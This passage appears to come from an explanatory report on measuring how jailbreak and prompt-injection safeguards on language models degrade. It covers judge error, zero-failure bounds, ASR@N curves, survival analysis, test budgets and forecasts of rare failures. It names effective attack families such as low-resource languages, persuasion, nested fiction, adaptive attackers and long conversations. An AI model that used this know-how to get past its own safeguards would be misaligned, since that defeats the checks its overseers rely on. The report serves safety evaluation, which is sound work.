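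| Judge | All eight attacks | Rarely spoken languages | Persuasion | Nested fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 68.3% | 96.0% | 62.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 62.7% | 6.7% | 0% |
| Language model | 26.8% | 2.7% | 52.7% | 37.3% |

The first two judges rated rarely spoken languages the most successful attack, while the third rated them the least successful and persuasion the most. No judge was stricter than the others on every attack. The classifier counted far more successes than the language model for rarely spoken languages, but far fewer for persuasion and fiction.

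Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for these answers, so they can't say which judge was closest to the truth. In their separate test of 100 answers per request, one person reading informally found a success on about 42% of requests. That is much closer to the language model's 50% than to the classifier's 80% or the phrase-matching program's 100%. But the language model also wrote the persuasive prompts, so it isn't an independent judge of the attack it ranked first.

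Comparisons between models seem to be more stable. Vicuna-7B was the weakest of the three models according to every judge. *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) compares two judges on 79 models. The judges gave different absolute success rates but ranked the models in much the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 means identical rankings.

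### False peaks at 0 and 1

If a judge makes mistakes at random, the success rate it reports for a request is

reported rate = (share of harmful answers caught) × (true rate) + (share of harmless answers flagged) × (1 − true rate)

Suppose a judge catches 80% of harmful answers and flags 10% of harmless ones. A request that always succeeds will seem to succeed 80% of the time, and one that never succeeds will seem to succeed 10% of the time. Random mistakes therefore pull both peaks of a bimodal distribution towards the middle. False peaks come from a judge that repeats the same mistake.

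A false peak at 0 appears when a judge consistently misses one kind of harmful answer. The classifier's score of zero for nested fiction may be an example, since the language model counted 56 successes in the same 150 cases. The same thing happens when a judge declines to grade harmful answers and the tester records them as safe.

A judge that consistently flags one kind of harmless answer produces a false peak at 1. The phrase-matching program did this by counting mere translations of a request as successes.

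Repeated attempts can turn even a judge's random mistakes into a false peak at 1, as in the earlier example of a judge that flags one harmless answer in 500. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that flags 1% of harmless answers will wrongly count about 39.5% of requests as broken after 50 attempts each.

Some judges miss enough harmful answers to distort the measured failure rate. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares judges with human labels on 596 answers. A purpose-built classifier caught 97.4% of the harmful answers, and 83.5% of the answers it flagged were harmful. For three general chat models, about 81% to 94% of the flagged answers were harmful, but the models caught only 6% to 65% of the harmful answers. With the worst of these models as the judge, a request that always got a harmful answer could look almost perfectly safe.

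Judges' mistakes also cluster on particular requests. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checks four judges against 6,642 human labels and reports that their accuracy varied considerably from request to request. On some requests, almost all the judges gave the same wrong verdict. Three of them judged 51% to 59% of all answers correctly, but only 17% to 30% of the answers that all the other judges got wrong. A majority vote among judges therefore won't remove the false peaks.

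The overall accuracy is close to guessing, but the test was unusually hard. People labelled only answers that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, which left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would get right.

The study also corrects attack success rates for false alarms. In one comparison, this correction moved the attack that makes random changes to the text from most successful to least successful. This doesn't undermine the results of Hughes and colleagues for the same attack, because they checked every apparent success by hand. The correction may be too harsh, since it multiplies the success rate by the chance that a single flagged answer is harmful, even though a request with ten flagged answers is more likely to have at least one real success than a request with one.

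### What zero failures shows

A run of tests with no failures puts an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, so a tester can be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

*A Multi-Agent LLM Defense Pipeline Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that its defences reduced the attack success rate to 0% in an evaluation with 400 tests. The defences were switched on in only 200 of those tests, and the other 200 measured what happened without them. By the rule of three, no failures in 200 tests puts the true rate below 1.5%, rather than the 0.75% that 400 tests would support.

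The upper limit of 1.5% is too low if the tests weren't independent. Hossain and colleagues used only 55 distinct attacks and ran them repeatedly. If an attack that fails once would always fail, there were effectively 55 tests, and the limit is about 5%. The 200 tests also covered three different defences. Two of these faced only 15 distinct attacks each, so on the same assumption the limit for each is about 18%.

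These limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. One of the three defences was a filter that used patterns from the same collection of attacks, so its perfect score is unsurprising. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might design new injections to get past their defences. Nasr and colleagues used adaptive attacks to break safeguards that had reported attack success rates near zero.

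Testing too few requests can also make a gradual failure look sudden. Suppose the true failure rate roughly triples with each increase in stress, from 0.1% to 0.3%, 1%, 3% and 10%. A tester who makes 50 attempts at each level could easily see no failures at the first three levels, one or two at the fourth and about five at the last. The safeguard would seem to work perfectly and then suddenly start failing. Schaeffer and colleagues found the same effect in arithmetic, where small models that had seemed unable to do the sums got some right when tested on enough questions.

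The same caution applies to individual requests that no attack has broken. Suppose 60 requests each survive 20 attempts. None of the 1,200 attempts succeeded, so the average attack success rate across these requests is probably below 0.25%. But the rate for any one of them could still be 10% or more, because 20 attempts are too few to rule that out. A tester should therefore record these requests as unresolved, along with the number of attempts, instead of counting them as safe.

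The limit is weaker still if the judge misses some harmful answers. If it catches only a share *r* of them and misses the rest at random, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 3/(r × n). With no recorded successes in 400 attempts, the upper limit on the true rate is about 1.2% if the judge catches 65% of harmful answers, and 12.5% if it catches 6%.

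## Which metrics and stress tests show how a safeguard degrades?

To see how a safeguard degrades, a team has to raise the pressure in steps until the safeguard fails, and keep the result of every attempt instead of only the average. The test could go like this:

1. Choose stress axes that fit the threat. Anyone can fine-tune an open model, so its developer should vary the number and proportion of harmful training examples. A company that only sells access to a chatbot can skip that axis, but it should vary the number of attempts and the length of conversations. For a monitor, useful axes include the length of transcripts and the number of alerts per reviewer.
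2. Collect requests that would do harm if the model answered them, and attacks from several families. At least one attack should be adaptive, and one should simply repeat the plain request.
3. Raise the stress in wide steps, then add steps where the curve bends.
4. Try every request several times at every level of stress, and carry on after a success.
5. Grade the severity of every failure.
6. Check the judge against human labels, separately for each model and attack.
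7. Go beyond the stress that ordinary users or likely attackers would apply, until the safeguard fails.

Choosing the test requests takes care. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts. Of the ten about political activities, only one would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy, so a high success rate on those ten meant little. They also sent the plain prompts, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a high temperature. For 83% of the prompts, at least one answer counted as a success. The best of 17 published jailbreaks had a reported rate of 88% on the same model, with a slightly different judge. A team that doesn't also test plain repeated requests can easily credit a jailbreak with successes that come from repeated sampling.

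For the third step, suppose the failure rate is 2% after 10 turns of conversation and 90% after 100. The team tests next at about 32 turns, the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, and then keeps testing at the midpoint of whichever half contains the larger rise in the failure rate. After four rounds, the longest conversation in the remaining range is only about 15% longer than the shortest. The team also tests a few other lengths to check for a second steep rise that the search would miss.

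Severity grades can go out of date. Anthropic has published a draft scale for jailbreaks in cybersecurity, with levels from 0 to 4, each meant to be several times as serious as the one below. The scale combines four factors: how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to discover. Only the first factor measures the severity of a single answer, since the others describe the jailbreak. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds a famous software flaw. That would have been serious in December 2021, when no other tool could find the flaw, but it scores zero today because every scanner detects it. A team should therefore keep its transcripts so that it can grade them again later.

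The judge needs a separate check on each model because its error rates can differ between models. Suppose two models each give harmful answers half of the time. On the first, the judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of harmless ones, so the measured attack success rate (ASR) is 60%. On the second, it catches 76% and wrongly flags 16%, so the measured ASR is 46%. Chouldechova and colleagues use these same rates to point out that the judge is right 80% of the time on both models, so its overall accuracy doesn't reveal the difference in its errors.

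The last step matters because a test without failures gives only a lower bound on what the safeguard can withstand. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company dropped two of its prompt injection tests because recent models had saturated them. Anthropic instead used the stronger coding attacker described earlier, which broke 38 of 40 scenarios on Claude Fable 5.1 without added safeguards. That success rate doesn't predict how often real attacks would succeed, but it was measured under conditions where the safeguard fails, which the easier test can't reveal.

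### What each measure shows and misses

No single number can summarise a degradation profile, but a handful of measures cover most of it.

| Measure | What it shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Histogram of success rates by request | Whether failures pile up on a few requests | Rates too low to show up in the attempts made |
| ASR@N curve | What a persistent attacker achieves | Attackers who learn from refusals |
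| Worst attack family | What someone who knows the best attack achieves | Attacks that nobody tried |
| Union over attacks (Union Coverage) | How many requests at least one attack can break | Whether variety or extra attempts made the difference |
| Share of failures above each severity level | Whether failures get worse as well as more common | Extreme failures too rare to appear in the test |
| Time or cost to first failure | How much effort the safeguard demands | How harmful the failure is |
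| Steepest slope | How suddenly protection disappears | Anything that happens between two test points |
| Margin | How far normal use is from the steep part | Steep parts on axes that nobody tested |
| Time to detect and repair | How long a failure lasts | Failures that nobody detects |

The Safety Stability Index can't replace the histogram, because it measures consistency rather than safety.

Attack success rates from an ASR@N curve are comparable only when N is the same. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which a new attack succeeded on 89% of requests and an older one on 31%. The new attack counted as a success if any of 392 answers to a request was harmful, while the older attack got one answer per request. Even a 1% chance of harm per answer gives a 98% chance of at least one harmful answer in 392.

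The steepest slope a team measures depends on which points it tests. Suppose a chatbot fails on 1% of requests at 10 turns, 1% at 20, 2% at 30, 30% at 40 and 85% at 50. The steepest slope is 5.5 percentage points per turn, between turns 40 and 50. A team that tested only at 10 and 50 turns would measure a slope of 2.1. Slopes on different axes also have different units, so it helps to convert them into an attacker's hours or dollars before comparing them.

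In the same example, suppose 99% of ordinary conversations end by turn 15 and the developer will tolerate a failure rate of 5%. The failure rate crosses 5% somewhere between turns 30 and 40, so the margin is at least 15 turns. This margin protects ordinary users from an accidental failure, but an attacker will keep talking past it unless the developer ends conversations within it.

The total harm from a failure depends on how long the developer takes to detect and repair it. If attackers make 1,000 attempts a day and 1% succeed, they get ten harmful answers a day. A developer who takes ten days to notice and another 20 to repair the safeguard lets through 300. One who contains the failure by suspending the feature on noticing lets through 100. So it is worth timing detection, containment and repair separately. A developer can measure these times before a real incident by having its own testers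 use a new jailbreak on the live service without warning the people who run the monitor.

### When a test ends without a failure

Time to first failure is hard to average because some tests end before the safeguard fails. Suppose ten experts each search for a universal jailbreak for up to 40 hours. Three succeed, after 5, 12 and 30 hours. Two leave without success after 10 and 20 hours, and the other five run out of time. The three successes take about 16 hours on average, but that figure leaves out the seven experts who didn't find a jailbreak.

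Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a trial ends, uses the unfinished searches as well. At each success, the standard method (Kaplan–Meier) takes the share of people still searching who didn't succeed at that moment, and multiplies these shares together:

9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 = 0.66

The safeguard therefore has about a 66% chance of withstanding one expert for 40 hours. The median time to failure is longer than 40 hours, but the data can't show how much longer. If an expert's chance of success were the same in every hour, a better estimate of the average time to failure would be the total hours of searching divided by the number of successes, 277 / 3, or about 92 hours.

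The method assumes that people who leave early would have been as likely to succeed as those who stay. If they leave because they are making no progress, the estimate will understate how well the safeguard works.

When testers find no jailbreak, the rule of three still gives a lower limit on the average time needed to find one. Anthropic reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours attacking Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak. If the chance of success is constant over time, this rules out an average shorter than about 25 hours, with 95% confidence. Testers also spent 1,700 hours on the production version of Anthropic's classifiers without finding a universal jailbreak, which rules out an average shorter than about 570 hours. Both limits apply only to people with similar skills and tools.

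*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies survival analysis to AI agents that receive harmful requests in several languages. Time here is the number of attack strategies tried, and the main quantity is the hazard, the chance that a strategy succeeds when all the earlier ones have failed:

h(s) = P(first success at strategy s, given no success before s)

To compare languages, the study fits a Cox model, a standard method for estimating how much a factor multiplies the hazard. If a language had a hazard ratio of 2, each strategy would be about twice as likely to succeed in that language as in English. The model gives each harmful request its own baseline hazard, so easy requests don't make a language look more dangerous than it is.

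The hazard can fall over repeated attempts even when no request has become safer, because the easy requests drop out first. For the imaginary safeguard with a long tail from the earlier table, where success rates follow Beta(0.2, 1.8), 10% of first attempts succeed, but only 1.7% of eleventh attempts do on requests that resisted the first ten. A rising hazard is more worrying, because it suggests that the attacker is learning or that the safeguard is wearing down.

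### A plan with 24,000 responses

Suppose a team has 200 requests and six families of attack, and makes 20 attempts with each combination. That takes

200 × 6 × 20 = 24,000 responses

spread over 1,200 combinations of request and family. With each family, the team makes 4,000 attempts, which is enough for a fairly precise average. If the true ASR is 10% and the success rates follow the same long-tailed distribution, the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of the six measured rates will tend to be a little too high, because the worst family is partly the one with the worst luck. If all six had a true rate of 10%, the highest would average up to 11.6%. Running the apparent winner again on new requests removes that bias.

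With 20 attempts per combination, the lowest nonzero success rate that can be observed is one in 20, or 5%. A combination with a true rate of 5% will show at least one success 64% of the time, and one with a true rate of 14% will do so 95% of the time. The plan can therefore find most combinations where attempts often succeed, and many where they succeed about one time in 20.

The test can't measure failure rates as low as one in 10,000. If every combination failed at that rate, the team would expect two or three failures in all 24,000 responses and would have a 9% chance of seeing none. It couldn't tell which combinations were worse. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure in any given combination, the team would need 30,000 attempts per combination, or 36 million responses in total.

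If the judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers at random, about 218 of the 1,200 combinations will seem to have failed at least once, even if none of them did. Someone should read every flagged answer from combinations with only one or two successes. At that error rate, they would have only about 240 false alarms to read.

The team could also divide the same 4,000 attempts in one family differently. The table shows four ways to do this, again assuming a true ASR of 10% and the long-tailed distribution. The last column shows the chance that the test includes a type of request that makes up 1% of the pool.

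| Requests | Attempts at each | Standard error of ASR | Rate that shows up on a request 95% of the time | Chance of including the 1% type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 0.5 points | 95% | nearly 100% |
| 800 | 5 | 0.7 points | 45% | nearly 100% |
| 200 | 20 | 1.3 points | 14% | 87% |
| 40 | 100 | 2.8 points | 3% | 33% |

Testing more requests gives a more accurate average and a better chance of finding a blind spot, so if the team only wants the average, it should try each request once. To measure how failures spread across requests, it needs to try each one repeatedly, which shows more precisely how often the safeguard fails on that request. It still shouldn't go far below 200 requests, since with 40 it would probably miss the blind spot.

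A two-stage test yields more information for the same budget. The team could first make five attempts with each of the 1,200 combinations, which uses 6,000 responses, and then use the remaining 18,000 on the combinations that look most informative. If there are 200 of these, each can have another 90 attempts. The averages should come only from the first stage, because the second deliberately oversamples unusual requests.

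Which requests need extra test attempts depends on the threat. Someone who keeps trying to get one particular answer will eventually be limited by the hardest requests, so forecasting ASR@N with a method like SABER takes more attempts at requests with few or no successes. If the concern is that any one of a million users gets a harmful answer, the extra attempts should go to the requests that most easily get past the safeguard, because those matter most.

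All of these responses measure the safeguard at only one level of stress, except when the stress is the number of attempts, which needs no extra responses. Testing five conversation lengths would take 120,000 responses. A smaller first sweep with 50 requests, two families and five attempts takes 500 responses per level, so the team can test eight levels with 4,000 responses and then run the full plan only at the levels on either side of the bend.

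### Forecasting failures too rare to test

*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a failure too rare for any practical test to find can still happen often once a model has millions of users. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to forecast such failures from a small test. The method builds on the fact that refused queries can differ widely in how likely they were to get a harmful answer. A refused query may have had a one in 1,000 chance or a one in a billion chance, and the difference matters when there are many more queries to come.

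They call that chance the query's elicitation probability. It is the same thing as a per-request success probability, except that every wording counts as a separate query. The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability *p* of each query in the test.
2. Convert each one into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, find the share of test queries that score at least as high, and fit a straight line to the logarithm of that share: log(share) = aψ + b.
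4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n to estimate the worst query among *n*.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent values follows one of three types of distribution, whatever distribution the values came from. Jones and colleagues assume that the largest scores follow the type called Gumbel, whose upper tail becomes a straight line on this kind of plot. They justify this by analogy with how models' errors shrink during training, so the choice rests more on how well the forecasts work than on a proof.

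Turned back into probabilities, the line means that −log p for the worst query falls as a power of *n*. Suppose it halves with each tenfold increase in queries:

| Number of queries | Elicitation probability of the worst one |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 10% |
| 1,000,000 | 32% |

A tester who asked 1,000 of these queries once each would have about a 0.6% chance of seeing a harmful answer, but a million queries would produce about six harmful answers. The measured probabilities would reveal this risk even if the smaller test found no failures.

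To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write as many as 100,000 queries about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects. They tested two Claude models from 2024 and versions of them without safety training, using 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the results for 10,000 to 90,000. Forecasts of the worst query's probability were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when 900 queries were used to forecast the result for 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by a factor of over 1,000 on average. Only 34% of the forecasts were too low, and overestimating the probability is the safer error.

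The method did better at forecasting the share of queries that would exceed a given probability, with errors of around a factor of six. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was wrong by a factor of several thousand. This error isn't evidence against Biroli's log-normal model, which fits the bell curve to log p rather than to the score.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, because a developer can calculate that without generating any answers. A harmful answer could take many forms, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku, collecting at least 100 answers per query and checking them for a telling keyword. In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether any query's probability would exceed 50%. That accuracy is useful, but a developer would want it to be higher before relying on the forecasts for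 a weapons question.

All that sampling takes a lot of compute, and Jones and colleagues suggest two ways to reduce it. Since only the ten highest scores count, a tester can stop sampling answers to queries that clearly won't score high enough. The tester can also use importance sampling, which means collecting answers from a version of the model that gives harmful answers readily, then weighting each one by how much less likely the real model is to write it. If the altered model gives a harmful answer half of the time, and each of those answers is 5,000 times less likely from the real model, the real model's probability of giving a harmful answer is one in 10,000. A few hundred answers might be enough to estimate this, instead of tens of thousands.

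The method depends on the test queries coming from the same distribution as the real ones. If one in 1,000 of the million queries uses a new jailbreak that works half of the time, the service will give 500 harmful answers instead of six, and the original test could not have predicted the increase. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers adapt. The method is therefore better suited to accidents in ordinary use than to determined attacks, and it becomes more useful if the developer repeats it on recent traffic.

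The length of the extrapolation also matters. The experiments covered deployments up to 1,000 times larger than the test, but a billion queries is a million times larger than a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend that far, but Biroli's data on repeated attempts show that a curve can look straight over a short range and bend over a longer one.

Later work has focused on measuring the probabilities more efficiently. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) takes 7,725 queries (25 wordings of each of 309 requests) and forecasts the worst one from a random 30% of them. This test is easier than it sounds because the sample would have included some wordings of nearly every request, and the remaining set was only 2.3 times as large as the sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a way to estimate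 the probability of an individual rare event directly, which could provide better inputs for Jones and colleagues' forecasts.

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) trains agents so that a forecast from a small set of tasks matches their worst results on a larger set. A predictable agent could still be dangerous, but its developer would know how much safety margin to leave.

### What developers publish

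Reporting improved during 2026. In the middle of the year, according to VentureBeat, OpenAI gave only a single score for prompt injection. In September, it published success rates for up to 15 attempts. It also published a curve showing how often GPT-6 Astra withstands all *n* jailbreak attempts in conversations with an adaptive attacker, which is one minus ASR@N. OpenAI also gives confidence intervals for its tests with fixed jailbreaks, half of which came from an attacker it hadn't used in training.

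Some results are now nearly comparable between companies. On Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against Astra and, according to Anthropic, 1.0% of the time against Claude Fable 5.1. The two tests used almost the same number of attacks, but OpenAI tested Astra with its safeguards on, while Anthropic left out its safeguards specific to prompt injection. The rate for Claude Fable 5.1 also varied by setting, from 4.1% for computer use to 0.3% for coding and 0.0% for other tools, so the overall 1.0% is a poor guide for someone who wants an agent to operate a computer.

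Anthropic's counts of broken scenarios give some idea of how failures spread. Gray Swan's original coding attacker succeeded in 9.26% of attempts against Fable 5.1 without added safeguards. If every attempt had carried that risk, 200 attempts would have broken all 40 scenarios, but nine held out. (An older model answered 95% of the requests in that test, so the result describes the product more than Fable 5.1 itself.)

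Other evaluations still rely heavily on averages. OpenAI says that Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but neither company's jailbreak and prompt injection results include a success rate for each request, which would show how the remaining failures are spread.

OpenAI ran Astra on more than 54,000 simulated coding tasks from its own staff and reports about 53% fewer flags for misaligned behaviour at severity 3 or above than for GPT-5.6 Sol. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) notes that this kind of simulation measures events less precisely the rarer they are. A behaviour that never appeared in 54,000 tasks could still occur as often as once in 18,000.

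The UK AI Security Institute measures time to first failure in hours of expert work. Unlike the developers' automated tests, this covers an attacker who can invent new attacks. The figures would be more informative if the institute also reported the number of experts and the unsuccessful searches, so that readers could draw a survival curve.

### Cost, secrecy and new attacks

Testing like this costs more than measuring a single average, but the cost can be modest. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) lists a price of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. With 1,000 tokens in each direction, the 24,000 responses would cost about $1,150, plus the cost of the judge. Testing agents could cost far more. If each attempt involved reading 500,000 tokens, the same plan would cost at least $96,000 at that price. Tests may also need repeating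 often, since Fable 5.2 came out ten weeks after Fable 5.1. A developer could repeat the full plan when it changes a safeguard and otherwise retest only around the steep part.

Publishing a degradation profile could help attackers. An ASR@N curve reveals little that they can use, but someone who reads that a chatbot's refusals collapse after 45 turns knows exactly what to try. Developers can instead publish a minimum, such as "no measurable loss of protection up to 30 turns", and give the exact breaking point to government testers. They can also wait to disclose a weakness until they have repaired it. Customers lose little from this because they mostly need to know the margin.

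The hardest objection to answer is that the set of attacks to test isn't fixed. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol within 15 attempts 20.0% of the time on Gray Swan's July benchmark and 27.0% of the time in OpenAI's September figures, after Gray Swan had added new attacks, so the rate may have risen without any change to the model. A team can keep one set of attacks constant to follow trends and update another to estimate the current risk, as long as it reports the two separately. Even then, somebody may find a better attack the day after the test, so the measured margin is only an upper limit on the real one.
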